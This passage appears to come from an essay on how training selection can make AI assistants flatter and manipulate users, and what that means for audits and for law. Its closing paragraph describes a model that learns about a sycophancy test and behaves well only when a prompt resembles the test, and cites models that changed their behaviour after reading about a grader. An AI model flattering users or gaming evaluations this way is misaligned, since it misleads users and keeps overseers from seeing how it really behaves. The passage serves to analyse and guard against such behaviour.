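Selection also favours a representation only where it increases reward. If all the evaluators like praise, a model that praises everyone scores as well as one that studies each person. A comment on *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* implies that planning might even reduce reward if it made the model slower. Another comment there rejects the argument that planners are likely because there are more possible planning models than other kinds, unless the argument also considers which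 kinds neural networks tend to learn.

The objection seems right when graders' preferences vary from task to task, because training immediately rewards a model for working out those preferences. It is weaker for evaluator shift. Training rarely rewards effects that take months to appear, and the few choices made in an outer loop can favour a plan that already exists but can't create one.

Even if selection eventually produces models that plan, the distinction still matters for any particular model. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* notes that models that behave almost identically in training can act very differently in deployment, depending on their motives. For example, a model that praises people out of habit will probably keep doing so when nobody is rating it, while one that praises them to get good ratings may stop.

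### What this means for developers

Even if auditors examine a praising assistant and find no plan to influence its users, its scores can still exceed its true value by four points, and the next round of selection can widen the gap. The audit provides useful evidence about the model but little about whether the developer is choosing models well. To judge that, the developer needs an independent measure of quality, with results broken down by type of user so that the average doesn't hide harm to a small minority.

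Laws that depend on intent could also miss manipulation that results from selection. Carroll and colleagues note that market manipulation has to be intentional in the United States but not in the United Kingdom. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) suggests attributing the designers' intentions to an AI system, or asking whether harm was foreseeable, as courts do in negligence cases. Foreseeability fits selection better, because a company can foresee that rewarding thumbs-up clicks may increase flattery even if neither the company nor the model intends it.

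A model that plans could adapt faster than selection can. Suppose a developer adds a sycophancy test before each release. If flattery is only a habit, the lineage will change over several rounds as the developer rejects the worst candidates. A model that plans could learn about the test from documents in its training data and, within a single release, stop flattering people whenever a prompt resembles the test. Højmark and colleagues' models changed their behaviour after reading about a grader, without receiving any reward from it. Developers therefore need some tests that models haven't read about, and they need to compare how a model behaves with and without signs that someone is grading it.
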